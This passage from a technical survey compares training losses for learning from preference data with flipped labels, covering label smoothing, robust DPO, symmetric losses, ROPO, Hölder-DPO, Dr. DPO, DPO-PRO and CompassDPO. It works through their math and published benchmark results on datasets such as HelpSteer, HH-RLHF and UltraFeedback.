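| Forward correction | 0.12 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Co-teaching | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Optimal transport | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | not tested | not tested | 0.34 | 0.80 |

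Forward correction and co-teaching helped only slightly, even under the equal flip rates they were designed for. Newer classification methods did much better, and the best reached an $R^2$ of 0.28 on HelpSteer under equal flip rates. The team's new method had the highest $R^2$ in each comparison. The gains also shrank after policy training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the optimal-transport reward model raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful answers, from 72.7% to 74.5%.

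CleanRM needs some labels known to be right because, as Pan and colleagues note, noisy labels alone generally cannot show how often each response's label is wrong. If 60% of the labels on some kind of answer are positive, 60% of those answers could be good with no labels flipped, or all of them could be good with 40% of the labels flipped. Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the data as clean labels before adding any flips. A second small network estimates the two flip rates, $\mu$ and $\nu$, for each response, and training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar responses. The reward model then trains on Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, using each response's estimated rates.

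Replacing the individual flip rates with one global rate cut $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10, and keeping the individual rates but switching to forward correction cut it to 0.23. The drop with a global rate agrees with a remark in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang et al., 2024) that methods for instance-independent noise suited preference data poorly. However, the test probably overstates how well CleanRM works, because a reward model's predictions determined the simulated flip rates, and a similar network can learn such a pattern easily.

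Access to clean labels did not guarantee good results. Three older correction methods that also used the clean 5% scored between 0.08 and 0.12 on HelpSteer, well below the optimal-transport method, which used no clean labels. The clean labels were the dataset's original ones, including any mistakes its annotators had made.

Pan and colleagues leave a version for comparisons to future work. Its clean set would be more expensive, because one careful vote is not enough to label a close pair reliably. If 70% of careful raters prefer A to B, even the majority of five votes favors B about 16% of the time.

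## Label smoothing and loss correction

A developer who has estimated the flip rate, for instance from double-labeled pairs, can build the estimate into the training loss. A single rate $\varepsilon$ then applies to the whole dataset, and nobody has to decide which labels are wrong. Three losses use $\varepsilon$, and they behave very differently when a label contradicts the model's prediction.

### Three losses built on one flip rate

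Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the usual loss on a pair with margin $m$. The same pair with its label reversed would have the loss $\ell(-m)$. Label smoothing mixes the two:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model learns to give the chosen response an 80% chance of winning instead of 100%. The loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 here, and rises again at larger margins. Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in a 2023 technical note and called it conservative DPO. The limit on the margin still allows a large change on a single pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with a margin of 1.39 has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about a million.

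Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{debiased}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, applies the 2013 correction for noisy classification labels, with equal flip rates in both directions. Like the original correction, it is right on average over the flips. The same formula also works for a reward model and for preference losses other than the logistic one. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) adopts it for a variant of DPO that scores each segment of a response separately.

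The third loss, the mixture likelihood, uses the probability of the label as the dataset records it. Either the rater voted that way and the label survived, or the rater voted the other way and the label flipped:

$$\ell_{\text{mix}}(m) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(m))\big].$$

Christiano et al. (2017) assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which gives this loss with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Forward correction gives the same loss when each example is a pair. If the flip rate is known and equal for all pairs, this loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the data.

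The first two losses look more complicated than they are. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, they reduce to

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \ell_{\text{debiased}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Smoothing charges a fixed price for every unit of margin, and debiasing pays a fixed bonus.

### The pull on a contradicted pair

With smoothing, a label pulls on the margin with the ordinary strength $\sigma(-m)$ minus $\varepsilon$, and with debiasing the strength is $\sigma(-m)$ plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the pulls are as follows, with a minus sign where the loss pulls against the label:

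| Margin | Plain loss | Smoothing | Debiased loss | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −4, the model strongly favors the response labeled as worse. Smoothing still pushes the model toward the label with four-fifths of the force of plain DPO, and debiasing pushes harder than plain DPO. Only the mixture loss gives the label little weight, because by Bayes' rule a label that contradicts a margin of 4 has a 7% chance of being genuine when 20% of labels are flipped. The weakness of this loss is that it relies on the model's current predictions, so correct labels have little effect on pairs where the model is confidently wrong.

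The debiased loss pulls the margin towards the labeled preference by more than $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ however large the margin grows. This bound is 0.33 at 20% flips and 2 at 40%, so the loss on any single label falls towards minus infinity. Flipped labels keep training in balance by pulling the other way. Suppose the model favors the better response by a margin of 4, all honest raters prefer that response, and one label in five is flipped. The four correct labels pull the margin up by 0.351 each and the flipped one pulls it down by 1.315. The net upward pull is 0.09, the same as five correct labels would give under plain DPO.

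That balance holds only on average. With one label per pair, the correct and flipped labels that offset each other belong to different pairs, and they cancel only while the model treats those pairs alike. Once the model can tell the pairs apart, every label, including the flipped ones, pushes its own pair's margin in the labeled direction without limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that an rDPO update on a flipped label goes further in the wrong direction than a DPO update, but they argue that rDPO still does better overall because flipped labels are the minority.

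The noise in the loss also grows with the margin. Between a correct and a flipped label, the debiased loss on a pair varies with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|,$$

which at a margin of 4 is 2.7 for 20% flips and 9.8 for 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the same best policy and keeps the variance bounded if the policy's scores are bounded. But it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise does not improve.

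The choice among the four losses makes little difference at the start of DPO training. Every margin is zero, so each loss weights all pairs equally, and the first update has the same direction under all four. Only its size differs, and an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its steps, removes most of that difference. The updates diverge as the margins grow.

### Where each loss settles

For the same pair, with a true reward gap of 2 and many votes, 20% of them flipped, plain training learns a gap of 0.99. The debiased loss and the mixture both recover the true gap of 2. Smoothing learns a gap of 0.56, which is further from the truth than plain training gets.

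On average, label smoothing has the same effect on the loss as randomly flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$, in addition to the flips already in the data. With 20% real flips and 20% smoothing, the model learns what it would have learned from 32% flips without smoothing. The largest reward gap it can learn from the votes on one pair falls from 1.39 to 0.75. With 40% real flips and 40% smoothing, that gap falls from 0.41 to 0.08.

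Because the logarithm is concave, the smoothing loss is never below the mixture loss, so training with it lowers an upper bound on the mixture loss. The two are equal only at a margin of zero. At a margin of −4, the smoothing loss is 3.22 and the mixture loss is 1.56. For a single label, the mixture loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while the smoothing loss starts to rise once the margin passes 1.39. A low smoothing loss guarantees a low mixture loss, but minimizing the smoothing loss does not minimize the mixture loss.

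The case for smoothing is therefore that it gives training a finite stopping point on memorized labels, which plain DPO lacks. This limits overconfidence on both correct and flipped labels. It also makes the gaps smaller, though a developer may be able to recover them by lowering $\beta$.

### Tests of the debiased loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for rDPO under three main conditions. The flip rate is known, the policy is linear in a fixed set of $d$ features, and the responses of the starting model cover the feature space. With $n$ pairs, the trained policy's reward then falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order

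$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

rDPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same guarantee as on clean data. The Fisher information calculation for close pairs gave the same factor, so the correction wastes little data on those pairs.

The order of growth omits a constant that can be very large because it includes the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope over the range of possible margins. If margins can reach 10, this factor alone multiplies the bound by about 22,000. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that more data does not remove. The theorem does not prove that rDPO is better at any particular dataset size, because it has no counterpart for plain DPO on flipped labels.

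On close pairs, plain DPO and rDPO learn nearly the same thing, apart from scale. Label flips multiply small gaps by about $1-2\varepsilon$, and rDPO's debiased loss divides them by the same factor. A developer could get almost the same policy from plain DPO by multiplying $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. Simulations by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. With labels flipped at random, the angle between the estimated and true preference directions was 0.383 for both methods. The total error, which also counts the size of the estimate, fell from 0.632 with plain DPO to 0.406 with rDPO. The mixture did slightly better than rDPO on both measures.

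The first language-model test used the film-review task on which Fujisawa and colleagues later tried their estimator, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs after reversing 40% of the labels. The table gives the mean reward, where 1 is the most positive:

| Training labels and loss | DPO, 200 steps | DPO, 1,000 steps | Reward model, then PPO |
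|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, debiased loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The debiased loss matched the result of training on clean labels, while smoothing did worse than uncorrected DPO. The size of the gap each loss can learn can explain this order. With 40% of labels flipped and $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most about 58 if it learns from many votes, and smoothing by a factor of about 2. Reward rises the further the policy moves toward positive sentiment, so undoing the compression of these gaps helps a lot in this task. Plain DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would be a useful control, since it would also move the policy further.

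The reported standard deviations measure differences between reviews, not how much the results would vary if training were repeated. They match what scores of only 0 and 1 would produce, so most reviews apparently scored near one of those values. A mean of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.32, then indicates that roughly 88% of the reviews were positive. Plain DPO dropped to 0.72 at 400 steps before it recovered, so its scores also depend on when training stops.

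Smoothing helped with PPO. A reward model's scores can shrink without changing order, whereas a DPO margin measures how far the policy has moved. Smoothing may also have kept the reward model from memorizing flipped labels, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran a second test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, assuming a flip rate of 10%, and measured how much tuning raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement over the starting model was 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the debiased loss. For GPT-2 Large, it was 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. The three methods ranked in the same order as on the film reviews, and Luo and colleagues later found the same order on a newer model trained with the true flip rate.

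### Tests of smoothing

Smoothing has better support as a remedy for overfitting in reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order. They measured the strength of each preference by the pair's average margin across the ten models, then trained a new model on only the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. With soft labels, the training loss could not reach zero, and the model did significantly better on held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that hard labels let the model learn surface patterns.

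These pairs probably had the fewest wrong labels in the dataset. Among the 500 held-out pairs with the strongest preferences, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time. The gain from smoothing therefore came mostly from restraining the model on pairs that were too easy, so it is not a good measure of robustness to flipped labels. Wang and colleagues also report that smoothing reduces the harm from noisy data, and they recommend it particularly for ambiguous pairs.

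The least favorable results for smoothing come from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Its version of conservative DPO replaces the fixed target $1-\varepsilon$ with a separate target $\hat p$ for each pair, the probability with which Google's PaLM 2-L, acting as an AI judge, preferred the first response. If the judge is 70% sure, the margin stops at 0.85. Plain DPO used the same judgments rounded to a winner and a loser. The experiments tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small language model, on about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday goals. PaLM 2-L was both the opponent and, in an instruction-tuned version, the judge of the win rates:

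| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Conservative DPO trailed plain DPO by 10 points with 10% of labels flipped, but it already trailed by 7 points with no labels flipped, so the flips explain little of the gap. The researchers ran each setting with one random seed and tested on 861 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

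The effect of smoothing varied with how confident the AI judge was. On the original pairs from three standard datasets, where most of the judge's preferences were either near certainty or near a tie, conservative and plain DPO scored within about a point of each other against PaLM 2-L. Smoothing lowered the win rate most when its targets were least confident, on a version of the planning data that excluded all pairs where the judge was at least 80% sure. There, the win rate was 68.6% for conservative DPO and 84.8% for plain DPO.

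The researchers attribute this to "objective mismatch". Conservative DPO predicted the judge's preferences on held-out pairs best on average, but it wrote worse responses. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which rewards rise steadily across 100 actions and the training data contain a cluster of low-reward actions. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action stayed in the low-reward cluster, while plain DPO moved to better actions.

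In the toy problem, conservative DPO arguably achieved the goal of RLHF, which is high reward without straying far from the reference. Plain DPO exaggerated the reward gaps and therefore moved further from the reference. Whether exaggeration helps depends on $\beta$ and on how the developer measures success. The language-model runs on the planning data used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 for both methods, so a lower value for conservative DPO might have narrowed the gap between them.

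Geometric DPO, the method that the researchers propose, uses the judge's confidence to scale the margin instead of the target:

$$\ell_{\text{geo}}(m) = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big).$$

A near-tie then has almost no influence. Suppose the judge is 55% sure and the margin has grown to 4. Conservative DPO shrinks the margin with strength 0.43, whereas geometric DPO increases it with strength 0.04. Geometric DPO did best in every row of the table, with $\beta$ set to 0.3 after a search over values between 0.1 and 0.5.

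In another version of the noise test, the researchers replaced each soft label with its average over possible flips. With 10% flips, a label of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Conservative DPO scored 73.3%, 72.1% and 71.9% on these averaged labels at the three flip rates, close to its scores on flipped labels. This would be expected if smoothing and random flips compress the gaps in the same way.

One result favored smoothing. Conservative DPO beat plain DPO by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness when both were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together. The two datasets often reward opposite behavior, such as a detailed answer and a short refusal, and a loss that discourages extreme margins may work better on such conflicting data. But the differences are small given that they come from single runs.

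### When the assumed rate is wrong

All three losses need a value for $\varepsilon$, and the consequences of a wrong value depend on the loss. Take again a true gap of 2 with 20% of labels flipped and many votes:

| Assumed flip rate | Gap learned with smoothing | Gap learned with the debiased loss or the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 3.10 |
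| 30% | 0.37 | no finite value |

Underestimating the flip rate is fairly harmless for the debiased loss and the mixture, since the learned gap falls between the uncorrected and the true one. Overestimating it inflates the gap, and the margin grows without limit once the assumed rate exceeds the share of votes for the worse response, here 27%. For a pair with a true gap of 4, that share is 21%, so an assumed rate of 22% is already too high. Past this threshold, the mixture's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the debiased loss's gradient stays roughly constant. In practice, margins stay finite because many pairs share the same weights and training runs for a limited number of steps.

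Label smoothing errs in the opposite direction from loss correction by shrinking the reward gap, and it shrinks the gap further as the assumed flip rate rises. It never reverses or inflates a preference, so it is safer when a developer knows little about the flip rate, but it is the least useful method when the rate is known.

In Luo and colleagues' simulations with clean labels, correcting for nonexistent flips raised estimation error from 0.162 with plain DPO to 0.311 with the mixture and 0.445 with rDPO. On real text, loss correction rescued Kong and colleagues' DPO runs on Golden HH but hurt them on the harder OASST1, where honest minority votes are probably more common.

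Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. This is difficult because the held-out labels are usually as noisy as the training labels. The plain loss on such labels is lowest for a model that also predicts the flips, so tuning on it favors no correction. Tuning on the debiased loss doesn't work either, because a higher $\varepsilon$ lowers that loss on every pair with a positive margin, whether or not the model has improved. Validating on a few hundred carefully checked pairs would avoid both problems.

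The mixture likelihood is the exception. It is a probability of the observed labels, so its values are comparable across flip rates, and a developer can fit $\varepsilon$ as one more parameter. On close pairs, though, the likelihood depends almost entirely on the product $(1-2\varepsilon)\,m$, so a high flip rate with large gaps fits as well as a low one with small gaps. Only lopsided pairs can distinguish the two, and raters may mislabel those less often, as with planted pairs.

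## Losses that limit the influence of contradicted pairs

Among the losses built on a flip rate, only the mixture likelihood gives little weight to strongly contradicted labels, and a developer has to supply or fit the rate. Several other losses limit the influence of these labels without a flip rate. Using them assumes that such labels are wrong more often than right, which is reasonable when flips are random and the model already ranks most pairs correctly.

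The table compares four of these losses with DPO. Each number is a loss's pull on a pair's margin, divided by that loss's pull at a margin of zero.

| Margin | DPO | Sigmoid | Ramp | ROPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

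### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues applied the symmetric losses from classification to DPO margins and named the method SymPO. For such a loss, $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is constant, so random flips below one half leave the best model unchanged. Their two main losses are

$$\ell_{\text{sigmoid}}(m) = \sigma(-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(m) = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \tfrac{1-m}{2}\right)\right).$$

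The sigmoid and ramp losses both stay between 0 and 1. The sigmoid loss has a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of $m = 0$ and shrinks as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. The ramp loss has a constant gradient for margins between −1 and 1 and zero gradient outside that range.

The best model is again guaranteed to rank responses in their true order. As with the logistic loss, the proof assumes that the model can set each pair's margin separately, but the guarantee for the sigmoid loss holds without this assumption. The loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin grows in the majority's direction, so scores in the true order, spread far enough apart, approach the lowest possible loss on all pairs at once. With enough data, the sigmoid loss would therefore rank responses A and B from the earlier example correctly, where the logistic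 loss reversed them. Gradient descent may still fail to find this solution because the loss is not convex.

In exchange for this robustness, the model loses all information about the size of reward gaps. The optimal margin is unlimited whether a pair's votes split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Honest minority votes on a 70–30 pair have no lasting effect, and only the length of training and the model weights shared across pairs keep the policy from treating the majority's choice as certain.

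Nishimori and colleagues also suggest that their analysis covers an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. But that annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer, and the proof requires error rates below one half. A model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the annotator's preference for GPT-4 as readily as one trained with the logistic loss.

### ROPO and Hölder-DPO

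Liang and colleagues keep a small part of the logistic loss in their method, ROPO:

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

At the default of $\alpha = 14$, ROPO's loss is about 0.25 times the logistic loss plus 3.5 times the sigmoid loss. Its gradient is largest at a slightly negative margin and shrinks as the margin becomes more negative, but it levels off at a quarter of its peak instead of reaching zero. The logistic part grows without limit, so the combined loss is neither bounded nor symmetric, and the proofs of noise tolerance cover only the sigmoid part.

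Liang and colleagues kept the logistic part because it leads to softer preferences, which they hope will protect minority views. At $\alpha = 14$ it protects them only a little. When many votes on a pair split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest if the model predicts 95 to 5, a margin of 3.0 instead of the 0.85 that would match the votes. In their tests, smaller values of $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summaries.

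ROPO combines this loss with iterative reweighting. It gives each of the $N$ pairs a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \frac1N\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i = (1-\rho)N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\rho$ is the share of pairs to drop. For a fixed model, the best weights are 0 for the pairs with the highest losses and 1 for the rest. Training therefore alternates between updating the model and choosing which pairs to drop. Neither step raises the weighted loss, so the loss converges, but this does not prove that the dropped pairs are flips. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20%, which they link to published noise estimates of 20–30%.

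Hölder-DPO reduces the pull of extreme pairs to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues start from the fact that ordinary DPO fits the model to the labels by minimizing a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to outliers. They replace it with a more robust measure called the density power divergence. With $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model gives to the label, the loss for a pair and its pull are

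$$\ell(m) = -(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \text{pull} = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2.$$

Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and argue that DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and two other variants do not. They did not examine the sigmoid and ramp losses, under which the influence of extreme pairs also falls to zero.

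Their proof concerns the effect of a small share of flips, but a stronger result follows from the formula at the default setting $\gamma = 2$. The loss is then $2p^3 - 3p^2$, and its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to −1. Hölder-DPO at its default is therefore a symmetric loss, so random flips at any rate below one half do not change its best model. Its pull is proportional to the square of the sigmoid loss's pull, so it drops off much faster as $m$ moves away from zero.

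### Results with added flips

Nishimori and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each loss. The table gives win rates against a reference response, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss without filtering | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
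| Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points at 40% added flips, so more than half of the larger lead does not depend on the added flips. Flips already in the data may explain the 3.0-point lead, but so may the larger margins that a symmetric loss encourages. On HH-RLHF the lead was smaller, 1.3 points without added flips and 2.5 at 40%. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the sampled responses, so the differences may partly reflect chance in a single training run.

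With 40% of the labels flipped in the handwritten-digit experiment, the ramp loss reached 70.8% accuracy and the sigmoid loss 68.8%, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. On clean labels, the ramp and sigmoid losses scored 92.2% and 91.2%, slightly above the logistic loss. Symmetry alone does not ensure high accuracy. The unhinged loss, $1-m$, is also symmetric, but it gives every pair the same weight regardless of margin, and it reached only 77.7% with no flips and 61.6% with 40% flipped.

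In Liang and colleagues' ablation on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, ROPO's loss alone scored 89.2% without added flips, against 90.6% for DPO. This is weak evidence that the loss hurts performance on cleaner data, because the DPO score came from a published model that they did not train themselves. On Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, the full ROPO method beat the dataset's chosen summaries on 78.8% of prompts with no added flips and 79.2% with 40% added flips, while DPO fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. The new pairs that ROPO adds during training probably account for part of its 22-point lead without added flips.

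Fujisawa and colleagues tested larger models on the OASST1 conversations after flipping 40% of the labels. GPT-4 preferred Ministral-8B's response to the dataset's chosen response on 63.1% of prompts when the model was tuned with Hölder-DPO, compared with 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. The methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model. Without results on unflipped labels, we can't tell whether the higher-scoring losses resist flips better or are better in general.

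They then used Hölder-DPO to clean data, training Phi-2 with it on the original HH-RLHF and removing the pairs to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. They used their estimate of the flip rate to decide how many pairs to remove. Every method had a higher win rate when trained on the remaining pairs, and plain DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

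Fujisawa and colleagues explain that simpler losses align models more effectively once the noise is removed. The shape of the losses supports this, because Hölder-DPO reduces the influence of every pair whose margin is away from zero, including correct labels to which the model assigns moderately low probability. DPO on filtered data keeps the full influence of any such labels that pass the filter. A bounded loss may therefore be more useful for finding suspect pairs than for training the final policy, although this comparison covers one dataset and a small model.

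### Reweighting and relabeling within a limit

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model on the least favorable data within a set distance of the data that researchers actually have. Junkang Wu and colleagues applied the idea to preference pairs in 2024 with Dr. DPO. The objective, as Fujisawa and colleagues give it, is

$$-\beta'\log\ \overline{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}},$$

where the overline is an average over pairs and $\beta'$ sets how far the weights may move from equal.

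Dr. DPO is a best-case method, although Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, count it among the worst-case methods. Its objective is the minimum, over all reweightings of the pairs, of the weighted average loss plus $\beta'$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. The minimizing weights are proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so contradicted pairs count less. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair at a margin of −4 gets 1/55 of the weight of a pair at 4, and the objective is $-\log$ of one minus the average sigmoid loss. Over a full dataset, its best model is therefore the same as SymPO's with the sigmoid loss. As $\beta'$ grows, the weights approach equality and Dr. DPO approaches ordinary DPO.

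Kim and colleagues' own method, DPO-PRO, does train against the worst case, but only for the labels. It needs a probability $q$ that the first response is better, for example from repeated queries to an AI judge. For each pair, training assumes the least favorable probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

Here $\rho$ limits the change in the label. The worst case is always the one that contradicts the model's current preference. If $m$ is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss works out to

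$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

as long as the shifted probability stays between 0 and 1. The last term is a charge on any preference, right or wrong, and it is highest for close pairs. With $q = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the model learns 55.5% instead of 70%, and its margin drops from 0.85 to 0.22. For any $q$ between about 35% and 65%, the best margin is exactly zero.

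DPO-PRO does not reduce the pull of contradicted labels. If $q = 0.9$ and the model strongly prefers the other response, the assumed probability rises to 0.995, which strengthens the pull towards the label. DPO-PRO therefore restrains confidence, much like label smoothing, and further shrinks gaps that flipped labels have already compressed. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the extra term disappears, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO unless the developer smooths the labels first.

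Kim and colleagues tried three values of $\rho$ and found that small values tend to work better at low noise and large values at high noise. A developer can't easily use that rule without clean test data. When $q$ is the average of $n$ votes, $\rho = 1/n$ is a possible starting point because it allows a shift of one standard error. This limit accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for flipped labels, because random flips shift lopsided pairs the most and the limit allows those pairs the least movement.

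They tested the method on UltraFeedback with a model of about three billion parameters. To simulate flips they mixed each probability with its reverse, so 30% noise turns a preference of 90% into 66%. Win rates are against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Reward model as judge, no noise | Reward model as judge, 30% noise | GPT-4o-mini as judge, no noise | GPT-4o-mini as judge, 30% noise |
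|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 40.3% | 33.5% |

Without noise, the largest limit scored 2.6 points lower than DPO under the reward model and 3.4 points lower under GPT-4o-mini. The smallest limit scored 2.8 points higher than DPO under one judge and 0.5 points lower under the other. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines on reward-model measures at every noise level, but at 30% noise both DPO and Dr. DPO had higher win rates than DPO-PRO.

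At a noise level of 60%, DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ beat DPO, scoring 24.1% under the reward model against 21.8%. At that level, the labels favor the wrong response more often than not, since a true preference of 90% becomes 42%. All the noisy probabilities then lie between 40% and 60%, where the best margin at $\rho = 0.1$ is zero. The loss therefore favors leaving the starting model unchanged. This is a good outcome when most labels are wrong, but it provides little evidence about learning from noisy data.

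In a second task, a language model wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, while the more cautious Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO won 40.0% and 35.3%. At 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0%, while Dr. DPO rose to 54.8% and DPO-PRO to 63.9%. Noise should not improve a method by 29 points, so these figures probably contain a lot of random variation.

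### CompassDPO's limits on each batch

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first posted as wDPO, limits the influence of contradicted pairs within each small batch. In the paper's runs of plain DPO for three passes over the data, a growing share of each batch's gradient came from a few pairs, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO mixes the loss of the most contradicted pairs with the loss for the reversed label. A mixing weight of $w$ lowers the pull from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-w$, and the average weight in a batch can't exceed 0.3. CompassDPO also shrinks, but does not remove, the part of a loss above the batch's 70th percentile.

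They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model without safety tuning, on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a separate safety classifier judged whether responses were unsafe:

| Flipped labels | Win rate: DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO | Unsafe responses: DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
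| 10% | 45.1% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

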